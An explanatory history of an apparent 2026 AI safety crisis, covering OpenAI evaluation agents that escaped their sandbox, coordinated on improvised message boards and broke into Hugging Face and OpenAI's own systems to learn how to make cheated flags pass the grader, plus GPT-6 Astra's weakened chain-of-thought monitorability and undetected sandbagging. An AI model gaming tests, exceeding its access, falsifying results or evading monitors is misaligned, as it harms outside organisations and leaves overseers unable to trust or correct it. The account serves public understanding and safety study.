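# The AI lab crisis of September 2026: resignations, agent break-ins and calls to slow down

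## The ten days in outline

In September 2026 the leading American developers of artificial intelligence (AI) faced a public crisis over whether they could control the systems they were building. On 3 September OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and conceded that it was harder to monitor. Five days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at its rival Anthropic, resigned and accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives". Meanwhile, journalists were reporting more cases in which AI systems under test had entered other organisations' computers. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of several competitors agreed.

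The alarm began in July, when AI systems running in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The argument about the pace of AI development continued into December. The ten-day frame comes from a Reuters article published on 19 September, *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), which presented the events as a single chain.

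### The companies and how they compete

Bensinger and Seetharaman name five companies whose chief executives called for slower development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. It sells them by subscription to individuals and firms, and to developers who build the models into their own software. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them in much the same way, though it has presented itself from the start as the company that puts safety first. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models and has a large team applying AI to scientific problems, although Fortune (2026) reported in June a sense that science had become a lower priority there since ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft, an early backer of OpenAI, sells cloud computing and a family of assistants called Copilot. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes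 Grok.

The labs are competing closely, including on price. On the day of Astra's launch, Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that OpenAI would charge developers the same as Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1: $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) going into the model and $50 per million coming out. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their own leading models in the same week. As an indication of the scale of investment, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised processors at a single site in Texas.

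Spending on that scale needs investors, and investors want to see progress. *Two hours that changed AI* (Axios, 2026) described an afternoon in May when OpenAI announced that a model had solved a geometry problem open for 80 years, amid a stream of other news about revenues, markets and infrastructure. By September both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that Bensinger and Seetharaman put at well above $1 trillion. Anthropic's October filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That was more than fourteen times the figure for the same months of 2025.

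A company that slows down alone risks its customers and its share price, which is a reason both to take calls to slow down seriously and to doubt that anyone will act on them. A company in the lead has less to lose if everybody slows down together. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made this point against Amodei. Karpf agreed that an unregulated race for market share was dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning it and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

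### Terms

A *model* is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of data how to produce text, code or other output. Developers often refine it by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens the behavior that scored well. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, as GPT-6 Astra was in September 2026.

OpenAI presented Astra as the probable beginning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). People in the field use the term loosely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, while Bensinger and Seetharaman report that researchers warned the same month that AGI could be as little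 as three years away.

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In one OpenAI demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

A *swarm* is a large number of agents that exchange messages and divide work among themselves. Developers sometimes want this, and OpenAI trains some of its models to delegate parts of a job to other agents. In July, however, the company had meant its agents to work in isolation. Two people from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.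 About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or how it behaves, and the *grader* is the program that scores it. The evaluation behind the July incident was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. It switches some safeguards off to measure the upper limit of a model's ability, so an evaluation can be riskier than ordinary use.

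According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the grader would also check how they had found it, and many spent days looking for a way around that check, although OpenAI's version of the grader did not include one.

A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from outside systems. OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, where a model can, for example, edit a slide presentation without affecting anything else. They are rarely sealed completely. The July agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet, and they used that service to get out.

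*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with an old case from a boat-racing game, in which a program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly for points and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. A program can do this without being hostile if its score fails to capture what the developer wanted. The behaviour is harmless in a boat game but could do harm in an agent that can break into computers. Developers look for such behaviour partly by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before it acts. OpenAI's admission about Astra concerned tests of whether the model could evade this kind of oversight.

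*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. OpenAI said that other models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Anthropic said in mid-September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Neither company was describing a model that designs its successor with no people involved. Because the term covers a range, readers need a figure or an example to judge claims about it.

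*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The September debate often failed to distinguish it from lesser dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Societies could recover from such a disaster. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, was talking about everyone dying. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports Hubinger's estimate of that risk as above 10% within ten years. Hubinger's scenario requires further steps, so evidence for Amodei's is not automatically evidence for it.

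*Pacing*, a term from the proposals for a slowdown, means limiting how fast models' capabilities rise, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. It requires an agreed measure of capability. Kahn (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

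An *embedded evaluator* is an outside safety assessor who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares the role to that of the supervisors who work inside some banks. The METR investigation was a small-scale example, although its three investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and Amodei has a permanent arrangement in mind.

### Why 3 to 12 September

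Bensinger and Seetharaman begin their chain of events on 3 September, when OpenAI announced Astra at a press conference and acknowledged the limits of its control. They identify Coxon's resignation on 8 September as the turning point. The alarm reached the top of the industry on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay. The ten days include both 3 and 12 September.

The choice is reasonable for a history of public opinion, because Coxon, who was 27 and little known outside the field, reached an audience with his posts that months of technical reports had not. It is less complete as an account of causes. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind, the acceleration of AI research since about the summer and the Hugging Face incident, and both predate the ten days. Before Amodei's essay appeared, Pachocki of OpenAI had also called for a slowdown in AI research, and Altman had told staff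 the company was considering one, according to *AI's existential crisis explodes but AI companies plunge ahead anyway* (Hof, 2026), written on 11 September. Hof doubted that any of this would change much, since new products had kept arriving all week.

The dates of the break-ins need particular care because a break-in may become known long after it happens, whereas a resignation or an essay becomes news the same day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, within days of the intrusion, but the company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own.

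The breaches of OpenAI's internal systems took longer to become public. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported them on 6 August. OpenAI's later timeline puts the first unauthorised note between agents at 12 May and the first unintended internet access at 26 May, about ten weeks before the Axios story. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know what it meant. According to Bensinger and Seetharaman, most of the other intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged around September had also happened months earlier. The wave of disclosures that month is therefore weak evidence that agents had begun to escape more often.

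The table lists events in the order they became public. Amodei's essay gives only the month, so the exact day comes from *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

| Became public (2026) | Event | Took place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by AI agents of unknown origin | 10–12 July | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | 10–12 July | OpenAI |
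| 6 August | OpenAI's agents turn out to have breached the company's own systems first | May to early July | Axios |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations | May to July | METR |
| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra | Same day | Axios |
| 7 September | Press reports Pachocki's case for slower AI research | By 7 September | Hof |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Same day | Bensinger and Seetharaman |
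| 11 September | Press reports that Altman told staff OpenAI may slow down | By 11 September | Hof |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his plan for pacing | Same day | Franzen |
| Week of 14 September | President Trump denounces a "sick conspiracy" against AI | Same week | Hashim and colleagues |
| 16 September | OpenAI and Anthropic reveal six more attacks by their agents | Earlier, often by months | Bensinger and Seetharaman |
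| 24 November | Press reports Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity as a yardstick | By 24 November | Kahn |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman propose agreed limits on AI capability | Same day | The Next Web |

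## July and August: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face grew out of a routine test of hacking ability. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a two-month-old evaluation that Willison traces to a research paper of 11 May 2026. Its tasks use flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Google's V8 JavaScript engine, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Each agent was told to exploit one particular flaw and warned that reaching the flag any other way would count as a failure.

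Many agents had no way to comply. METR reports that the benchmark's creators estimate the intended flaw is of no use in 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that, according to its own records, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest, about 5%, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable size that was already public. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. Its chain-of-thought monitors covered many of its training runs but not this evaluation.

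### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file and left a note asking whether any other agent could upload it. It left the note on Artifactory, the internal service through which agents installed software, and other agents soon added their own requests. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights over the service.

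A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. OpenAI acknowledges that the on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the service and caused an outage.

OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages, and allowed cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July. The rebuild did not change the research model, which had been training while the earlier board was in use. By the evening of 8 July its agents were communicating again by a different method. The main board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within four hours, according to the investigators' METR summary, they had a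 cheat that worked for every task, although they believed the grader would reject it.

On 9 July an agent took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and agents then used it as a base. Modal's own platform was not breached. On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July agents began to extract files from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on the company's production machines.

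By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of those machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data, some of which they put on public pages, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent altered a private repository and proposed merging the change, but it never reached the live product. The same campaign also involved four accounts on other services. OpenAI said in an update on 28 July that the agents used two of these to relay traffic and store data, and only read the contents of the other two.

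The attack was heavily concentrated on 11 July, although the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described it as spread over six days. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, most of them on 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that some external process ended those runs but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

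### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to pick out serious warnings. The company then set AI agents to reconstruct events from more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

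In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI discovered that they were its own while investigating an alert about its research systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of the credentials after the attack.

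By OpenAI's own account, the delay was avoidable. The company estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight by then, but the June alert had reached its staff without that advantage.

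### 19 July: OpenAI's research computers

OpenAI learned the truth from an alert about a second campaign, which targeted OpenAI itself. On 13 July agents again obtained administrator rights over the software service. On 19 July they broke out of the service onto the machine running it and moved through connected systems.

In a separate evaluation run the same day, agents on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Agents then took full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. They reached credentials for the system where OpenAI stores its secrets and opened connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the public internet. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI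 said that customer data and products were unaffected.

The model in that separate run belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, although OpenAI stresses that its later training was different. On 28 July the company had announced that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That is compatible with the model's link to Astra, since this run targeted OpenAI rather than Hugging Face. But the July update did not mention that a model closely related to Astra had taken part in attacking the company's own research systems.

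OpenAI called the affair a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

### What METR could examine

METR had been pressing for outside investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers study the motives behind the worst ones. On 29 July, METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an investigation with Redwood Research.

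OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first message boards and the events of 19 July. The seven agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says that, apart from the marked redactions, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

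The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and soon had about 285. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. After METR pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited the team back in mid-August and supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

To test the new set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the agent behind each. They found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more. The figures of about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack therefore come from a nearly complete record.

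The analysis of that record is less reliable. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. The same model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not state explicitly that an agent had disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description.

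Readers on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to this choice of analyst and to OpenAI's control over the text. One argued that nobody should call the result independent, and asked for the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have. The complaint about the analyst applies more to METR's descriptions of what agents wanted, where a sympathetic analyst could easily mislead, than to the message counts, which don't depend on interpreting motives.

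### Why they attacked Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI said that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR concluded that most of them already had the flag, and that many were confident that no legitimate solution existed. They were instead trying to learn how the grader worked, so that they could make a stolen flag look honestly earned. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would give clues.

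METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model read their transcripts and labelled the reasons each agent had written down, often several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader, or reaching it directly | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
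| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and it considers the two motives hard to separate because an old transcript might serve either.

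The companies' later accounts moved closer to METR's. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face replaced its stronger wording about answer keys with a reference to apparent connections. In August OpenAI still listed the search for solutions as a main cause, but it also described agents that kept attacking Hugging Face because of what they believed about the grader.

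Whichever motive came first, the agents were trying to get a passing score, and neither company describes any wish to harm Hugging Face. That offers some reassurance about the agents' aims but very little about their methods, because they did all this for a test they could have passed on the first evening by submitting the flag they had.

### Agents that gave up their own scores

To learn about the grader, agents had to do experiments that could ruin their own runs. One agent with a large budget (the amount of computing it could do before its run ended) became an important organiser. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for the experiments.

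An agent with the handle KAM1196A had promised to attempt such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that the result "saves hundreds". In its working notes, KAM1196A recorded a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, weighed that against the value to the others, and concluded "We'll honor". METR could not confirm that it went ahead. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated for the same reason before deciding "Sacrifice rational". In a third case, an agent tried to force a reset of its own environment at another's urging. It never reported back, and its transcript ends immediately afterwards.

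The sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of a pass, because they had seen the flag by cheating and expected the grader to notice. The agent with the very large budget thought the value of its own run was "maybe already near zero". Others were about to run out of time anyway.

One agent, which had more to lose, had invented a type of experiment that many others then tried. Before its own trial, it estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20%, decided that the benefit was too small, and cancelled minutes before submitting.

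The agents still acted generously toward each other. Agents near the end of their runs passed on their notes, and some set up scripts whose results only others would see. METR looked for agents that took from the board without contributing and did not notice any.

### Did the agents collude?

METR mostly uses the terms collaboration and coordination. The press chose the stronger verb "colluded", as in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The debate about the incident also produced the phrase "fanatically devoted collective", which is harder to defend than "colluded".

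The logs contain a good deal of collusion. Agents often wrote that their actions fell outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They shared methods for deceiving the grader and for getting past automated security checks at both companies. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

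However, METR found that the agents often reasoned about fooling automated systems but rarely about fooling people. The agents colluded to cheat a test, but the logs do not show that they conspired against OpenAI's staff.

The evidence that the agents acted out of devotion is mixed. One volunteer wrote "We should obey collective", but only 21 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, while 97 gave learning about the grader as a reason.

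Some agents refused outright. One of them said the board's activity was "clearly unethical. We won’t." Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after one agent vetoed it on ethical grounds. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the Hugging Face credentials.

Agents also sometimes overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. OpenAI selected the fullest set of transcripts it gave METR by searching for contact with the board. The figure of more than 90% describes agents that had already spent hours on the board, so it may not apply to the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

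Ordinary causes explain much of the cooperation. Most of the agents were copies of one model with similar instructions, so when one agent adopted an idea, others were likely to adopt it too. METR thinks this may be why they understood each other's cryptic messages at once. OpenAI had also trained the model to work with other agents, and its review found that serious cases of unauthorised data-sharing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

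An agent trained that way might well treat a stranger's message as an instruction. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But OpenAI's training may not be the whole explanation, since METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is hard to reconcile with fanaticism, although OpenAI does not identify the model it tested, and its technical report calls the experiments preliminary.

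These explanations account for the collusion but don't make it less real. A company faces the same threat from 700 intruders whether they cooperate out of loyalty or because they are alike. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

To compare how much each cause contributed, researchers would have to rerun the evaluation with one thing changed, such as using solvable tasks or a model without the collaborative training. METR could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers. The logs show only what happened under the original conditions. They also include the reasons the agents wrote down, but a model that writes about honour before it acts may be acting for some other reason.

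Even the record of actions is imperfect. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the result of a command. All of these were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and neither organisation has said whether they do.

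## 3 to 7 September: OpenAI launches Astra and its chief scientist argues for slower research

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters on 3 September, eight days after publishing its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Much of the briefing was about the model's ability to use a computer as a person would. Brockman said it could fill out forms and move through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026).

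Brockman closed the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but his other remarks were more cautious. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (The New Stack, quoted by Spyglass) and said people could reasonably call Astra the first example if they wished. He said he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but it had come in pieces.

The test results show a large advance on OpenAI's earlier models. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 66% with the standard tools and 99.9% with an enhanced set. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 about 30%. But Astra scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was already on sale, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of many tests. Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute.

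Pachocki told the same briefing that "as models get more capable, understanding exactly what they can do gets harder". Bensinger and Seetharaman write that such concerns were not enough to delay Astra's immediate release, but on the first day only a limited set of organisations got access, mainly through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work. ChatGPT subscribers had to wait a few days. OpenAI had also held the model back earlier because of its hacking ability.

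In August OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the definition, so the company restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to selected partners.

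OpenAI also submitted Astra to the US government before release, under a voluntary agreement whose terms are not public. Brockman declined to describe the process.

### What OpenAI admitted about monitoring

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests, gives the fullest account of the monitoring problem. OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that a monitor that reads Astra's working notes is less likely to learn what the model did than one that reads GPT-5.6 Sol's.

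Much of the decrease comes from Astra writing shorter notes, and sometimes almost none. Where its notes are as long as Sol's, most of the gap disappears, though not in every test. Astra can also do more without notes. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, suggest that the length of task a model can manage without them may have grown about tenfold.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its notes. OpenAI measured this by giving models instructions about how to write them, such as using only lowercase letters. Among notes of similar length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. A model that can shape its notes on request may also be able to leave out something incriminating.

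Astra sometimes succeeded in evading its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. For instance, it could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so its reasoning should remain visible on tasks that need a lot of working out. Monitors caught far more sabotage when they could see the model's actions as well as its notes.

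OpenAI was still investigating the cause. It was fairly confident that its training had not put significant direct pressure on the notes, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not explain the increase in control.

The company released Astra anyway because it judged the model better behaved than its predecessor, Sol. In one test OpenAI gave both models very hard ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag in the surrounding test system, which they were not supposed to attack. At maximum effort Sol attacked that system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 serious flags for misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol.

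The planted-flag result is stronger evidence than the coding comparison because it depends on what the models did. In the coding comparison, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. If Astra's chain of thought reveals less, part of the apparent improvement may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

Outside testers gave further reasons for caution. AISI put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's notes mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under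 those conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Bensinger and Seetharaman summarised the admission as OpenAI being increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems. OpenAI conceded that monitoring had become harder but reported an improvement in control. But the evidence for good behaviour gets weaker as monitoring gets worse. OpenAI wrote that if monitoring declined as much with later models as it had with Astra, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to let monitoring decline beyond a certain limit, but didn't give a figure.

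Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might extend its monitoring of the notes, find ways to make models write more, or add activation monitoring, which reads signals inside the model's network. Axios reported that the company had called the decline serious.

### Pachocki's argument for slowing down

On 6 September, three days after the launch, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for slower research. The essay appeared on OpenAI's website under Pachocki's name and his title of chief scientist.

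AI has become more capable as developers have used more computing power. Pachocki begins by predicting that this pace will continue until AI increasingly drives its own development, and that the next few years will bring advances at least as large as recent ones. He bases this on internal results that he does not describe, so readers cannot check them.

He adds that developers do not fully understand what they are making. He describes AI as "grown more than designed" because training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times. The results of the largest runs sometimes surprise the people in charge of them. Current methods also improve easily measured skills faster than others, which makes it harder to tell how capable a model is overall.

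This would matter less if developers could count on a model's values. Pachocki separates *goal alignment*, whether an AI tries to do its task, from *value alignment*, whether it follows sound principles when instructions conflict or the situation is new. Value alignment is the harder problem because more capable models work in settings that look less and less like their training.

Developers have two main ways of working on it. They can reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on the situations that training covers. The Hugging Face agents, for example, kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking into other companies' computers. Developers can instead steer a model towards good character through the large body of text it first learns from. But if they then train it hard on difficult goals, it may learn to bend its principles to justify whatever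 achieves them.

Since neither method is reliable and no good theory predicts how a model will behave in new situations, developers have to check. OpenAI's main tool for this has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which works best if training never rewards or punishes the written reasoning itself. Pachocki says such monitoring is getting harder to maintain, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He expects confidence in monitoring to become the main limit on progress.

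Pachocki thinks the best argument against slowing down is that defenders need powerful models of their own, because other people's AI will attack computer systems and may help to create new weapons. Defenders also have only a short time to secure critical systems. He accepts this argument but calls racing ahead whatever the consequences absurd. He does not say how to slow the leading companies without helping attackers who ignore the slowdown, which is a serious gap in his argument.

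He wants companies to direct automated research towards safety and to coordinate to slow development when safety lags. He also wants their voluntary safety policies to become mandatory minimum standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until then he hopes for voluntary slowdowns because, he says, no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He does not ask for a halt, partly because safety research has so far advanced together with capabilities. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only once models reasoned in writing.

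That wording commits OpenAI to very little, since it names neither a date nor a rate. Pachocki also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, the development he is worried about, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He argues that this is where competition leads and that it may be the wrong choice for researchers collectively. He adds that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but not what would trigger that decision. (OpenAI did shelve a planned release, GPT-6.1 Astra, later in September.)

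Hof remained somewhat sceptical of the pessimists because he saw a lack of specific reasons why people could not control AI. Pachocki's essay gives specific reasons why developers might fail to notice a loss of control, but it does not show that they will lose control.

### How faster research shortens the gap between models

If recursive self-improvement makes research run at *s* times its former speed, what used to be a year's worth of progress takes 12/*s* months. At double speed, a company that releases a new generation of models after each year's worth of progress would release one every six months. A three-month safety review would then fill half the time between generations instead of a quarter.

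That assumes the speed doubles only once. If every new generation doubles it again and the first takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5, so four generations arrive in 22.5 months instead of 48. Mathematically, any number of further generations would fit into the following six weeks, but experiments take time and computing power, and researchers use up the easy ideas first. The main disagreement about recursive self-improvement is over how soon those limits take effect. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

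### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Code is the easiest thing to count. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024. METR (2026) pointed out in July that research is more than coding, but calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simple model where coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times the code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

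Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, Hashim and colleagues reported. That share is hard to convert into a speedup. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only a third faster. The real speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because the work AI leads still takes time.

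The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing around 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks.

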